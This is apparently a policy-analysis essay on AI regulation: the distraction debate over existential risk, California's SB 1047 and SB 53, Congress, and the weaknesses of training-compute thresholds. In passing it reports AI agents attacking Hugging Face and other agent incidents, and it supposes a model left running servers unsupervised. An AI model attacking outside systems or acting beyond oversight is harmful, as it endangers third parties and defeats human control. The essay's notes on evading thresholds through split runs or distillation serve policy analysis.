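Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction argument on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in all, most of them American and 1,500 British. One group read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. A second group read about immediate harms and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

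Participants then judged whether AI could cause each of a set of existential risks, immediate harms and benefits, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The headlines about extinction raised the rating of AI's ability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If such headlines distracted people from immediate harms, they should also have lowered the ratings for those harms. The effects on those ratings were as follows.

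| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 points supports the distraction argument. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, chance alone would produce about three significant results at the usual 5% level. After they corrected for the number of tests, the fall was just short of significant, and it did not appear again in the larger third experiment. The rise of 0.18 was the only effect in the table that was clearly significant after the correction. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

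The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop worrying about bias or lost jobs, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage. Participants also did not have to prioritize when rating the risks, since they could give every one ten out of ten. A legislature does have to prioritize, because its time for hearings is limited. The first two experiments also asked people to rank the risks, which is closer to making a choice, but the published analysis concentrates on the ratings.

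Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that messages centred on existential risk have not produced lasting public engagement, but that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Present harms may therefore help campaigners win support for oversight of large training runs.

### Where lawmakers' time and donors' money went

The experiments do not show what happens to political agendas, funding or regulators' attention, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. *Regulating AI* (2026) provides some evidence on lawmakers. It compared reports by AI committees in American states with research papers, mainly on how people interact with computers. Misinformation came up in 44% of the committee reports and overreliance on AI in decisions in 27%. None of the committee reports discussed AI systems that pursue their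 own goals or conflict with human goals, a subject that appeared in 48% of the papers.

Parliamentary debate on AI and work also concentrates on familiar harms. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) studied 33 parliaments and found that lost jobs and insecure incomes made up 53% of what members said about threats, but it did not compare this share with the time they spent on extinction. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found societal risks in 51% of a sample of North American news articles and existential risks in 7%.

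Existential risk has had more influence on diplomacy and philanthropy. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) mentions the summit that the British prime minister Rishi Sunak called in 2023 and the more than $600 million that went to the Future of Life Institute, but argues that the case for existential risk is not yet strong enough to justify this level of interest. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* describes how policymakers moved away from the subject at the 2025 Paris summit, and supports this shift because resources are limited.

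In November 2023, while extinction was prominent in the news, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms. Large donations for one cause do not show that another lost money. To show that one cause displaced another, a researcher would have to establish what donors or legislators would otherwise have done. The state committee reports are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the distraction argument, because those committees were not discussing runaway AI.

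### California's SB 1047

In 2024, California's legislature considered both kinds of bill in the same session. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 dealt with catastrophes and used a compute threshold. An early version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or models that developers could expect to perform comparably, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. By the middle of the year, the bill had dropped the performance test and required that the training also cost more than $100 million, according to a later analysis for the California State Assembly.

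The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) kept both conditions, which the first version of New York's RAISE Act also used. Without a new law, a California agency could have changed the number of operations starting in 2027, but the $100 million figure could only have been adjusted for inflation.

Before training began, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft and misuse, prepare a detailed safety protocol and be able to shut down training and every copy of the model it controlled. It would not have been allowed to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and the attorney general could have sued.

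The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from acts by a barely supervised model that would be crimes if a human committed them. The bill added other harms of comparable severity, but it did not mention extinction. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* describes the bill as aimed largely at existential risks, but Wiener told KQED that these were harms "people are trying to perpetrate today", such as shutting down the power grid or building a chemical weapon.

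The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15. According to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024), Elon Musk supported it, while the congresswoman Nancy Pelosi worried that it would harm innovation. Gluck's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024) reports that many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, strongly opposed it. Its backers included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Supporters argued in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that nearly all start-ups would have few or no new duties, and that many leading developers already ran similar tests voluntarily.

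### Newsom's veto and the way to SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by cost and computation instead of risk. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also criticised it for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and for applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He said any law should rest on empirical evidence.

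Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a disaster before acting, and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. But he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" of AI in the previous 30 days. In that session, the bill about catastrophe failed while many bills about present harms became law. Inside Global Tech notes that Colorado had also passed a law against discrimination by AI in May 2024.

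Newsom's objections call for different remedies. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, a law should cover more developers, but his concern for innovation is a reason to cover fewer. His point about high-risk settings applies well to software that screens patients or job applicants, but poorly to a model that somebody steals before release. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz replied that rules on use would let companies develop unsafe systems and then rely on unenforceable restrictions.

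Newsom then turned to a group of academics, who published a report on frontier AI policy in June 2025. They recommended more transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and independent assessment, and advised against relying on training compute alone. Wiener's new bill, SB 53, followed much of this advice. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, one version of the bill defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, and did not require audits until 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow.

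The final act lowered the number of victims to 50 and dropped the audits. It neither requires a built-in shutdown mechanism nor bans the release of dangerous models. But it kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, so Newsom signed a law that used the measure he had criticised a year earlier. The duties had changed much more than the threshold, which suggests that he could accept using compute to decide who must publish a safety plan, but not who must meet SB 1047's heavier demands.

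California added to these rules in 2026. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that Newsom signed SB 813, under which a state agency will designate independent organisations to assess new frontier models. He also signed AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors. Neither law includes the shutdown requirement from SB 1047.

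### Consumer and child-safety groups join the campaign

On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders and members of the US Senate. The signatories included AI safety groups, such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute, as well as Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies. They described the risks from the most advanced AI as "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), based on the summer's incidents with AI agents and whistleblowers' accounts.

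They asked for binding safety standards written by the government, not the companies. They also wanted mandatory independent audits, examination of models before internal or external deployment, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. They did not ask for a compute threshold or a limit on training.

The letter is good evidence that organisations concerned with present harms can support rules against catastrophe. The two causes share an argument, since a company whose products endanger users is a poor choice to write its own rules on loss of control. The letter is weaker evidence that both causes benefit equally. It lists further protections for children who use chatbots among the measures that "deserve Congress's attention", but not among its minimum demands, and it does not mention discrimination, surveillance or job losses.

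### The administration and the state laws

President Trump has resisted binding rules since he revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the organisation 80,000 Hours and wants AI development to slow down, says Trump strongly opposes slowing frontier AI development or imposing any binding regulation. The White House has instead offered a voluntary security framework. LaCasse reports that officials shared its outline with a handful of companies in August 2026 but did not publish the details. More than two dozen advocates from the left and the right asked for the details, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy went to court to get them.

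The administration used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026, although no general law defined what makes a model too dangerous. Without such a law, officials can act quickly, but developers cannot know the standard in advance, and the public cannot check whether officials apply it equally.

State laws are the main binding American rules on AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. The order's stated reason was that 50 different sets of rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups. It also called for a federal law that would override many state rules, but not those that protect children. An administration that wanted fewer rules on AI was therefore more willing to keep state laws on one present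 harm than those on catastrophic risk.

Members of Congress now disagree about which state laws a federal act should override. For example, an act might give companies 15 days to report a serious incident. New York's 72-hour deadline would then disappear if the act overrode all state rules on the subject, but remain if it overrode only weaker ones.

Representative Lori Trahan has moved towards the second approach, which the September letter also favoured. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it overrides only less stringent state laws and requires audits and disclosure when AI systems help to build their successors. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes. Under this approach, courts would have difficulty judging which law is stricter when a state sets a shorter deadline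 than Congress but a smaller fine.

### After the November elections

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that the issue of AI and data centres was a major factor in their choice of candidate. Because the question combined the two subjects, some of those voters may have been thinking of electricity bills rather than extinction risk. Wiblin cites polls in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want AI safety rules even if development slows.

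If every Democrat votes for a strong bill, it still needs four Republican senators to get past a filibuster. It then faces a presidential veto. Overriding the veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so the Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin doubts that they could win that many at present for rules strong enough to matter. He sees more hope in attaching provisions to bills that Congress must pass, such as the annual defence bill, and in making company staff answer questions under oath.

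Congress is also short of time, and existential risk and discrimination must compete for it with many other AI subjects. Lau and colleagues list promised inquiries into data centres, surveillance, chip exports and Nvidia. Representative Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, has not ruled out a select committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation, which can draft bills and investigate incidents but cannot pass anything by itself.

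### Stated reasons and suspected motives

Many critics go further and say that companies promote fear of extinction for their own benefit. In Scientific American, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender accused corporate laboratories of directing regulators towards imaginary scenarios. A law professor writing in Undark accepted that most signatories of a 2023 statement on extinction were sincere, but thought other motives were almost certainly involved too. In a version of the essay on Flux, he suggested that one motive is that warning about a hypothetical threat demands far less sacrifice from a company than dealing with the harm it already causes.

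Companies' actions are clearer from the record than their motives. Executives signed the 2023 statement and made voluntary commitments. In 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a bill that would have set binding rules against catastrophic harm. In September 2026, it lobbied Congress for mandatory national safety rules, as LaCasse reports, and said it would accept slower progress in its models' capabilities.

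People commonly suspect AI companies of using fear either to avoid regulation or to burden smaller rivals with it. If they wanted to avoid regulation, they would warn of disaster but fight binding laws, as OpenAI did when it opposed SB 1047 in 2024. If they wanted to burden rivals, they would welcome such laws, so OpenAI's opposition counts against that explanation. Its change of position in 2026 fits that explanation better, but the company may instead have been alarmed when its own agents attacked Hugging Face.

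Companies also have interests on the other side of the argument. Swoboda and colleagues name Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, among those who wanted attention to stay on current problems. Cohere criticised thresholds that it would have had to comply with if its models had grown large enough. Newsom opened his veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Their presence may have influenced him, but the reasons he gave were about risk, evidence and innovation.

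OpenAI's position on state laws would reveal more about its motives than its warnings do. The company says it supports both national rules and state legislation that strengthens AI safety. If it backed a federal act that overrode stricter state laws, the suspicion that it is acting out of self-interest would grow. Support for a federal minimum that California and New York could exceed would be evidence against self-interest, because the company would then have more rules to follow.

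## How well training compute predicts capability

A compute threshold identifies dangerous models only if compute predicts a model's abilities and those abilities predict how dangerous it is. Heim and Koessler relied on the first assumption when they recommended compute as an initial filter in 2024. Since then, developers have learned to get the same abilities with less training compute and to increase them further after the main training run.

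### Hooker's criticism in 2024

The computer scientist Sara Hooker disputed the link between compute and capability in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She concluded that thresholds as governments had designed them were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". At the time, she led the research laboratory of Cohere, which published its own criticism of thresholds that year.

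Much of her evidence is about small models that beat larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B. Aya 23 8B, from her own laboratory, has 4.5% as many parameters as BLOOM 176B and outperformed it. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, the best score by a model with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

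However, these comparisons use the number of parameters rather than the number of operations, which is what the laws count. By the 6ND formula, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, as much as training one with 180 billion parameters on about 670 billion tokens. Small models may have caught up partly because developers trained them on far more text. That would make the number of parameters a bad measure of capability, but it would not be evidence against using compute.

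Hooker's evidence on methods is more damaging to thresholds. Developers improved their models by removing duplicate text from the training data, teaching models to follow instructions, and letting them search documents or use software tools while answering. Most of these steps add few or no training operations. Hooker also expects that a new design will eventually replace today's neural networks, which learn rare facts very inefficiently, and that any threshold based on the old design would then be irrelevant.

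She also doubts that anyone can say which abilities will appear at which scale. Researchers often fit scaling laws to fewer than 100 models. The ability to write code has improved fairly predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, but many other abilities have improved erratically. Policymakers need forecasts several years ahead, where extrapolation is least accurate. She found no published justification for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 rather than some other number.

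A single compute threshold also affects fields unequally. Models for code and biology usually need less compute than general language models, and models that cover many languages need more. The US executive order's threshold of 10^23 operations for biology models did not solve this. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold without clearly posing more risk than earlier models. A developer could also avoid the threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set.

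One of her complaints is now weaker. She wrote that no rule explained how to count operations when a model has many "experts" or is trained in several stages. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines now cover fine-tuning and synthetic training data, and counting the operations that the chips actually perform settles the question about experts.

Hooker has since repeated her argument in the essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026) lists the same wins by Llama-3 8B and Aya 23 8B among its main points. Those models are now old, so the argument needs newer evidence.

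### Many benchmarks on one scale

Comparing models from different years is difficult because old models fail every question on a hard test and new ones pass every question on an easy test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The team, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and chose the values that best fitted the formula

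expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Some of the results for OpenAI's models are as follows. "High" means that the model spent a lot of computation on reasoning before it answered.

| Model | Capability |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 |
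| GPT-4o-mini | 1.66 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 |
| o1-mini, high | 2.16 |
| o4-mini, high | 2.47 |
| GPT-5, high | 2.65 |

Across the models, capability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. For models that share the same data and methods, Ho and colleagues write

C = k ln F + b

where F is training compute in FLOP, k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the methods. Their average value for k is 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds 0.39 to a model's capability. Better methods added about 0.30 a year at the leading edge, with compute held fixed. A tenfold advantage in compute is therefore worth about 16 months of progress in methods. By these figures, compute is a good guide to which of two models is more capable if developers built them at the same time with similar methods, but a bad one if they built them several years apart.

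Training compute can also fail to predict capability over shorter periods. The small model o1-mini scored higher than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released several months later. GPT-5 scored 0.56 higher than GPT-4.5, although Epoch AI estimates that it used less training compute. With GPT-4.5's methods, an improvement that large would have taken about 28 times as much compute.

The data also support Hooker's doubts about particular abilities. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula explained about 71% of the variation on average. A regulator could predict less than this before training, because the formula relies on the model's results in other tests.

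### How fast the compute needed for an ability falls

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lowers the compute needed to reach a given capability. In the formula above it appears as a rise in b, and the yearly fall in the compute needed is

e^(rise in b ÷ k) = e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

A developer needs about a sixth of the compute to match last year's model. This estimate is fragile because it depends on k, which Ho and colleagues could calculate for only three families of models, all versions of Meta's Llama. The compute needed falls fourfold a year based on one family and twentyfold based on another. The full range runs from no fall to a fiftyfold one.

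Other estimates are lower. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed, so a training run that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four estimates and gets a yearly factor of about 2.5, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. The main estimate is for the compute needed to run a model rather than to train it, so the pooled figure is only a rough guide to training.

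The choice of rate makes an enormous difference within a few years. Suppose an ability takes 10^26 FLOP today.

| Yearly fall | Basis | FLOP needed after one year | After three years | Time to fall below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Tadepalli, low end | 6.7 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 5.7 years |
| 2.5-fold | Tadepalli, central | 4.0 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^24 | 2.5 years |
| Threefold | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
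| Sixfold | Ho and colleagues, central | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 years |

If the training compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, an ability that starts at California's threshold drops below the European one in about two years. The cost falls even faster because chips also improve. If compute per dollar grows 1.3-fold a year, the cost of training a model with the ability in the table falls from about $125 million to about $2 million in three years at the threefold rate, and to about $260,000 at the sixfold rate.

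Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay written soon after the veto of SB 1047, describes the dilemma this creates for legislators. If they leave a threshold where it is, more start-ups will cross it as computing gets cheaper. If they raise it to spare the start-ups, small models as capable as earlier state-of-the-art ones will fall below it. The essay gives the example of models with 8 billion parameters that matched GPT-4 on key benchmarks within 18 months of its release.

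A single yearly rate of algorithmic progress may be misleading. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed recent improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and adding others from published research brought the total for small training runs to less than a hundredfold.

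Most of the remaining gain came from changes that help more as training runs grow. The largest was replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer. In the experiments, the LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolated to the scale of 2023, the changes together explain a gain of about 3,400 times. The extrapolation is very long, since the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters.

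If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the companies with the most compute have gained far more from better methods than people with a few chips. Measured progress would also slow if leading training runs stopped growing. That would help supporters of a compute cap, who would otherwise have to keep lowering the cap as methods improve.

But AI could also speed up this progress by doing more of the research. Tadepalli asks whether the speedup could sustain itself with no additional chips or human researchers. That would require AI to take over research tasks quickly enough and efficiency to grow faster than the research effort behind it. In logarithmic terms, efficiency has grown by about 0.92 a year and research staff by 0.86. The ratio is 1.07, so each doubling of effort has slightly more than doubled efficiency, but the plausible range for the ratio is 0.45 to 2.52.

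Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, though he says this share is not a probability. Most of the uncertainty comes from the rate of efficiency progress, which also determines how fast a compute threshold goes out of date. If progress became self-sustaining, even the table's sixfold rate might be too low.

### Danger at a fixed level or at the frontier

Falling compute requirements alone do not show that a threshold should be lowered. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model of a given quality. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021. The performance effect is that everyone, including the richest developer, gets a better model for the same money.

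Suppose a leading company trains its models with 10^26 FLOP and a start-up uses 10^24, and neither ever increases its compute. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the start-up can match the leader's original model after about four years. By then, the leader can use its 10^26 FLOP to train a model that would once have taken 10^28, and it has probably discovered new abilities. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect dangerous abilities to appear first in the models of the largest investors in compute and to spread to others later.

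The right compute threshold depends on the level of capability at which models become dangerous. For models that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, that level is fixed, because the pathogen gets no harder to make as AI improves. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, a threshold of 10^26 operations would have to fall to 3.7 × 10^24 after three years to keep covering such models.

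Hacking may be different, because if defenders use the best models to find and repair flaws first, an attacker with last year's model can do less damage. The danger then lies mainly at the frontier, as it does with abilities that no model has yet shown. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year. A threshold that kept pace with the frontier would rise from 10^26 to roughly 7 × 10^27 in three years, almost 2,000 times higher than the threshold for the pathogen.

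No single compute threshold can both keep up with the frontier and keep covering dangerous models for long. Hooker proposes instead a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover the top 5% to 10% of each year's models, ranked by several measures. This would keep up with the frontier, but it would stop covering a model that could help make a pathogen once enough other models overtook it.

Pilz and colleagues answer that watching the largest investors still addresses the worst risks "at least for a time", because governments can prepare during the delay before an ability spreads. They could, for example, screen orders for synthetic DNA or pay leading developers to build defences. How much this helps depends on whether defence is possible. In biology, even a much better model may not find a cure for a disease that a weaker one helped to create. The leaders' advantage also shrinks in fields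 where performance has a ceiling.

The delay may also be short. If methods improve between 2.5-fold and sixfold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would need between one and two and a half years to catch up through better methods alone. But Kapoor and Narayanan put publicly available models at most a few months behind the frontier, and Amodei puts Chinese models six to 12 months behind American ones. In Ho and colleagues' data, the ten best models lay within about 0.2 of one another, or roughly four months of progress at the frontier.

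If the followers really have much less compute, something besides ordinary algorithmic progress must be helping them. They may be learning from the leaders' published methods or from the outputs of the leaders' models.

### Computation after training

Inference compute is the computation spent when someone uses a trained model. A language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it produces, so the model with 200 billion parameters from the first worked example needs 4 × 10^11 operations per token. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes 4 × 10^14 operations. If the model first reasons for 100,000 tokens, the answer takes about a hundred times as many operations and is often much better. After 300 million of these longer answers, the model has used as much computation as its training did, but its official training total is still 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

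Repeated attempts are another way to turn inference into ability. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts, and a 99% chance in 500. This is useful only if someone can recognise the right answer, which is easy for a program that either runs or fails and much harder for a plan that nobody can safely test.

Hooker cites an estimate that some techniques of this kind improve a model's basic performance by a factor of five to 20. According to Hyperdimensional, OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, probably would not have met the definition of a covered model in SB 1047, a bill that its supporters wrote for the next generation of frontier models.

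Laws in California and Europe count the operations used for reinforcement learning after pre-training toward a model's training total, but these operations may add much more ability than the same number would have added in pre-training. In the data of Ho and colleagues, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

Substituting inference for training takes a lot of compute, however. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, the philosopher Toby Ord notes that each visible improvement in GPT models took about 70 times as much compute as the one before: 4 × 10^21 FLOP for GPT-2, 3 × 10^23 for GPT-3 and 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4. He sees the same need for exponentially growing resources in o1 and regards it as a sign of brute force. Inference also requires extra compute for every new task, whereas improving a model through training requires it only once.

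This limits who can use inference to get around a threshold, but well-funded companies and governments still can. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length. These figures are illustrative and have no experimental support. If they are roughly right, the second model would fall below every threshold now in law.

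Ansari compares the thresholds in the EU's AI Act, the revoked American order and the UK's non-statutory approach, and finds that none of them takes inference into account. The three American state laws have the same gap. The gap affects only which models the rules cover, because developers of models above the European threshold still have duties while people use those models.

Ansari then rates 20 measures a government could take to address inference directly. Some monitor use, such as by counting the tokens in each request. Others verify what a company reports, or enforce limits by capping a customer's rate of use, restricting the tools an AI agent can reach or switching a deployment off. Large providers already sell or use the technology behind 15 of the 20. For instance, they count reasoning tokens so they can bill customers for them.

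The rating means only that the technology exists, not that it would stop a determined opponent. None of the 20 measures is adequate against a state that runs the model itself. A person who downloads a model's weights can remove its built-in safeguards and run it where no provider is monitoring it. Ansari assigned the ratings himself, and a second person checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

A threshold on inference compute would also be an awkward replacement for one on training compute. A developer cannot know in advance how long customers will let the model reason, and monitoring individual requests intrudes on users' privacy far more than asking a company for the total compute used in one training run.

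### Distillation, split training runs and unpublished totals

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher". Suppose the model with 200 billion parameters writes 100 billion tokens of answers, which takes 4 × 10^22 operations. Training a student with 8 billion parameters on those answers takes another 5 × 10^21. Even if the regulator counts the operations that produced the answers, the total is about 270 times smaller than the compute used to train the teacher. The student will rarely equal its teacher at everything, but it may come close on the tasks the answers cover.

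Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models when they estimated algorithmic progress. A distilled model's own training compute explains little of its ability, but a regulator cannot leave such models out. A larger model may also have helped to train o1-mini, which would weaken the comparison between o1-mini and GPT-4.5.

Splitting a training run among several data centres leaves the total number of operations, and so the relation between compute and capability, much the same, but it makes the total harder for outsiders to see. Hyperdimensional raises this problem for rules that require data centres to identify customers who rent enough computing power for a large run. A customer who spread the work widely enough might never reach the limit at any one data centre. The essay adds that the technical obstacles are serious, since the chips must constantly exchange updates over long distances,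 and expresses little worry that leading American companies would hide their runs this way.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on figures reported by AI developers, and that none has an independent technical way to check them. Software can recognise AI training in a cooperative data centre with about 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

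The public knows even less. OpenAI described the design and training data of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023, as Pilz and colleagues note. Training totals for closed models are therefore mostly estimates by outsiders such as Epoch AI. A crude projection starts from Ord's figure of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and assumes fourfold growth a year. On that basis, a leading run at the end of 2026 would use about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, 400 times the European threshold and 40 times California's. This projection is unreliable for any particular model. Epoch AI estimates, for example, that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor.

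### Are the most capable models still the most compute-intensive?

Defenders of thresholds can accept most of these objections, because a first filter only has to separate models that might be dangerous from the great majority that are not. It can do this without ranking models correctly, as long as the most capable models are among those trained with the most compute.

Recent trends give this reply considerable support. In the data of Ho and colleagues, the frontier rose by about 0.55 a year. Fourfold growth in compute would account for roughly 0.24 of that and better methods for 0.30, so compute explains over 40% of the rise. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes 50% of the time. A separate analysis, which Tadepalli uses, attributes 46% of the growth in this measure to better methods and the rest to more compute.

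Compute may also predict capability because the companies that can afford the largest training runs can also hire the best researchers, and they keep many of their discoveries secret. A large training run is therefore a sign of a strong laboratory as well as a cause of a strong model. This means a regulator can use a compute threshold to identify the leading laboratories even if it overestimates how much compute itself contributes to capability. However, the regulator can still miss a small model built by a strong laboratory.

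Whether a compute threshold covers GPT-5 depends on where the threshold is set. If GPT-5 used at least as much compute as GPT-4, the European threshold covers it, even though GPT-4.5 used more. California's threshold is five times Ord's figure for GPT-4, so whether it covers GPT-5 depends on the model's training compute, which OpenAI has not published. The thresholds fail more clearly with DeepSeek-R1, which was among the strongest open models of early 2025 but took only about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, less than half the European threshold and a twenty-fifth of the Californian one.

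The defenders' reply therefore works better for dangers from the first models to reach a new ability than for dangers from later models that reproduce it. Companies still tend to reach new abilities with very large training runs, so a threshold of 10^25 or even 10^26 operations will probably cover most of the first models. But it will miss many of the models that match them a year or two later, which anyone may be able to download.

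## What capability leaves out, and the other tests proposed

The harm a model causes depends on what it can do, but also on who can use it, how well its safeguards work, how many people rely on it and what its owners connect it to. Training compute doesn't measure these other factors. Critics have therefore proposed selecting models for oversight by their test results, their developer's budget, their number of users or an estimate of the risk itself.

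### Equal capability, unequal risk

Suppose three companies train equally capable models that could help someone make a biological weapon, and one user in a million would try to make one. The first company keeps its model on its own servers and has 100 million users. Its safeguards stop 99 of the 100 who ask for help with a weapon. The second publishes its model's weights, and five million people download them. All five who want a weapon get help, because they can remove the safeguards from their own copies. The third never releases its model, so no customer can misuse it, but its engineers let the model run their servers unsupervised. The danger of losing control of a model may therefore be greatest at the third company.

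Cohere adds that compute doesn't account for training data, since a small model trained on hate speech can produce hate speech. It also notes that a model that searches a historical archive poses different risks from a similar model that summarises hospital patients' notes. Cohere compares judging both by their training compute to judging electricity by wattage without asking whether the current feeds a refrigerator or a dangling live wire.

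The objection is strongest for harms that grow with use. Biased hiring software does more damage the more employers use it, so a regulator concerned with discrimination needs to know about its use. But one person with a working pathogen could start a pandemic. A model that cannot help design a pathogen does not add to that risk in any setting. Capability therefore limits how much harm of this kind a model can do, while access and safeguards determine how close it comes to that limit. A rule applied before training would also be easy to evade if it relied on the developer's plans for release and safeguards, because the developer could still change them.

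### Biological models trained with little compute

Capability is a less useful guide when it means general ability. A general language model learns biology mostly from text, while a biological-sequence model learns from strings of the four letters of DNA or of the 20 amino acids that make up most proteins. Such a model can learn which changes a protein tolerates and suggest new variants. A drug company might use it to design an enzyme, and a hostile laboratory might use it to make a toxin or a virus more dangerous.

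These models can be small because their subject is narrow. By the 6ND formula, training a model with 5 billion parameters on 1 trillion letters of sequence takes 3 × 10^22 operations. A hundred chips at 40% utilisation would finish in about nine days, for roughly $37,500 at the rental price assumed earlier. This model would have fallen below even the American order's separate threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models. The draft treaty that forbids runs above 10^24 operations would permit it, subject to approval and monitoring.

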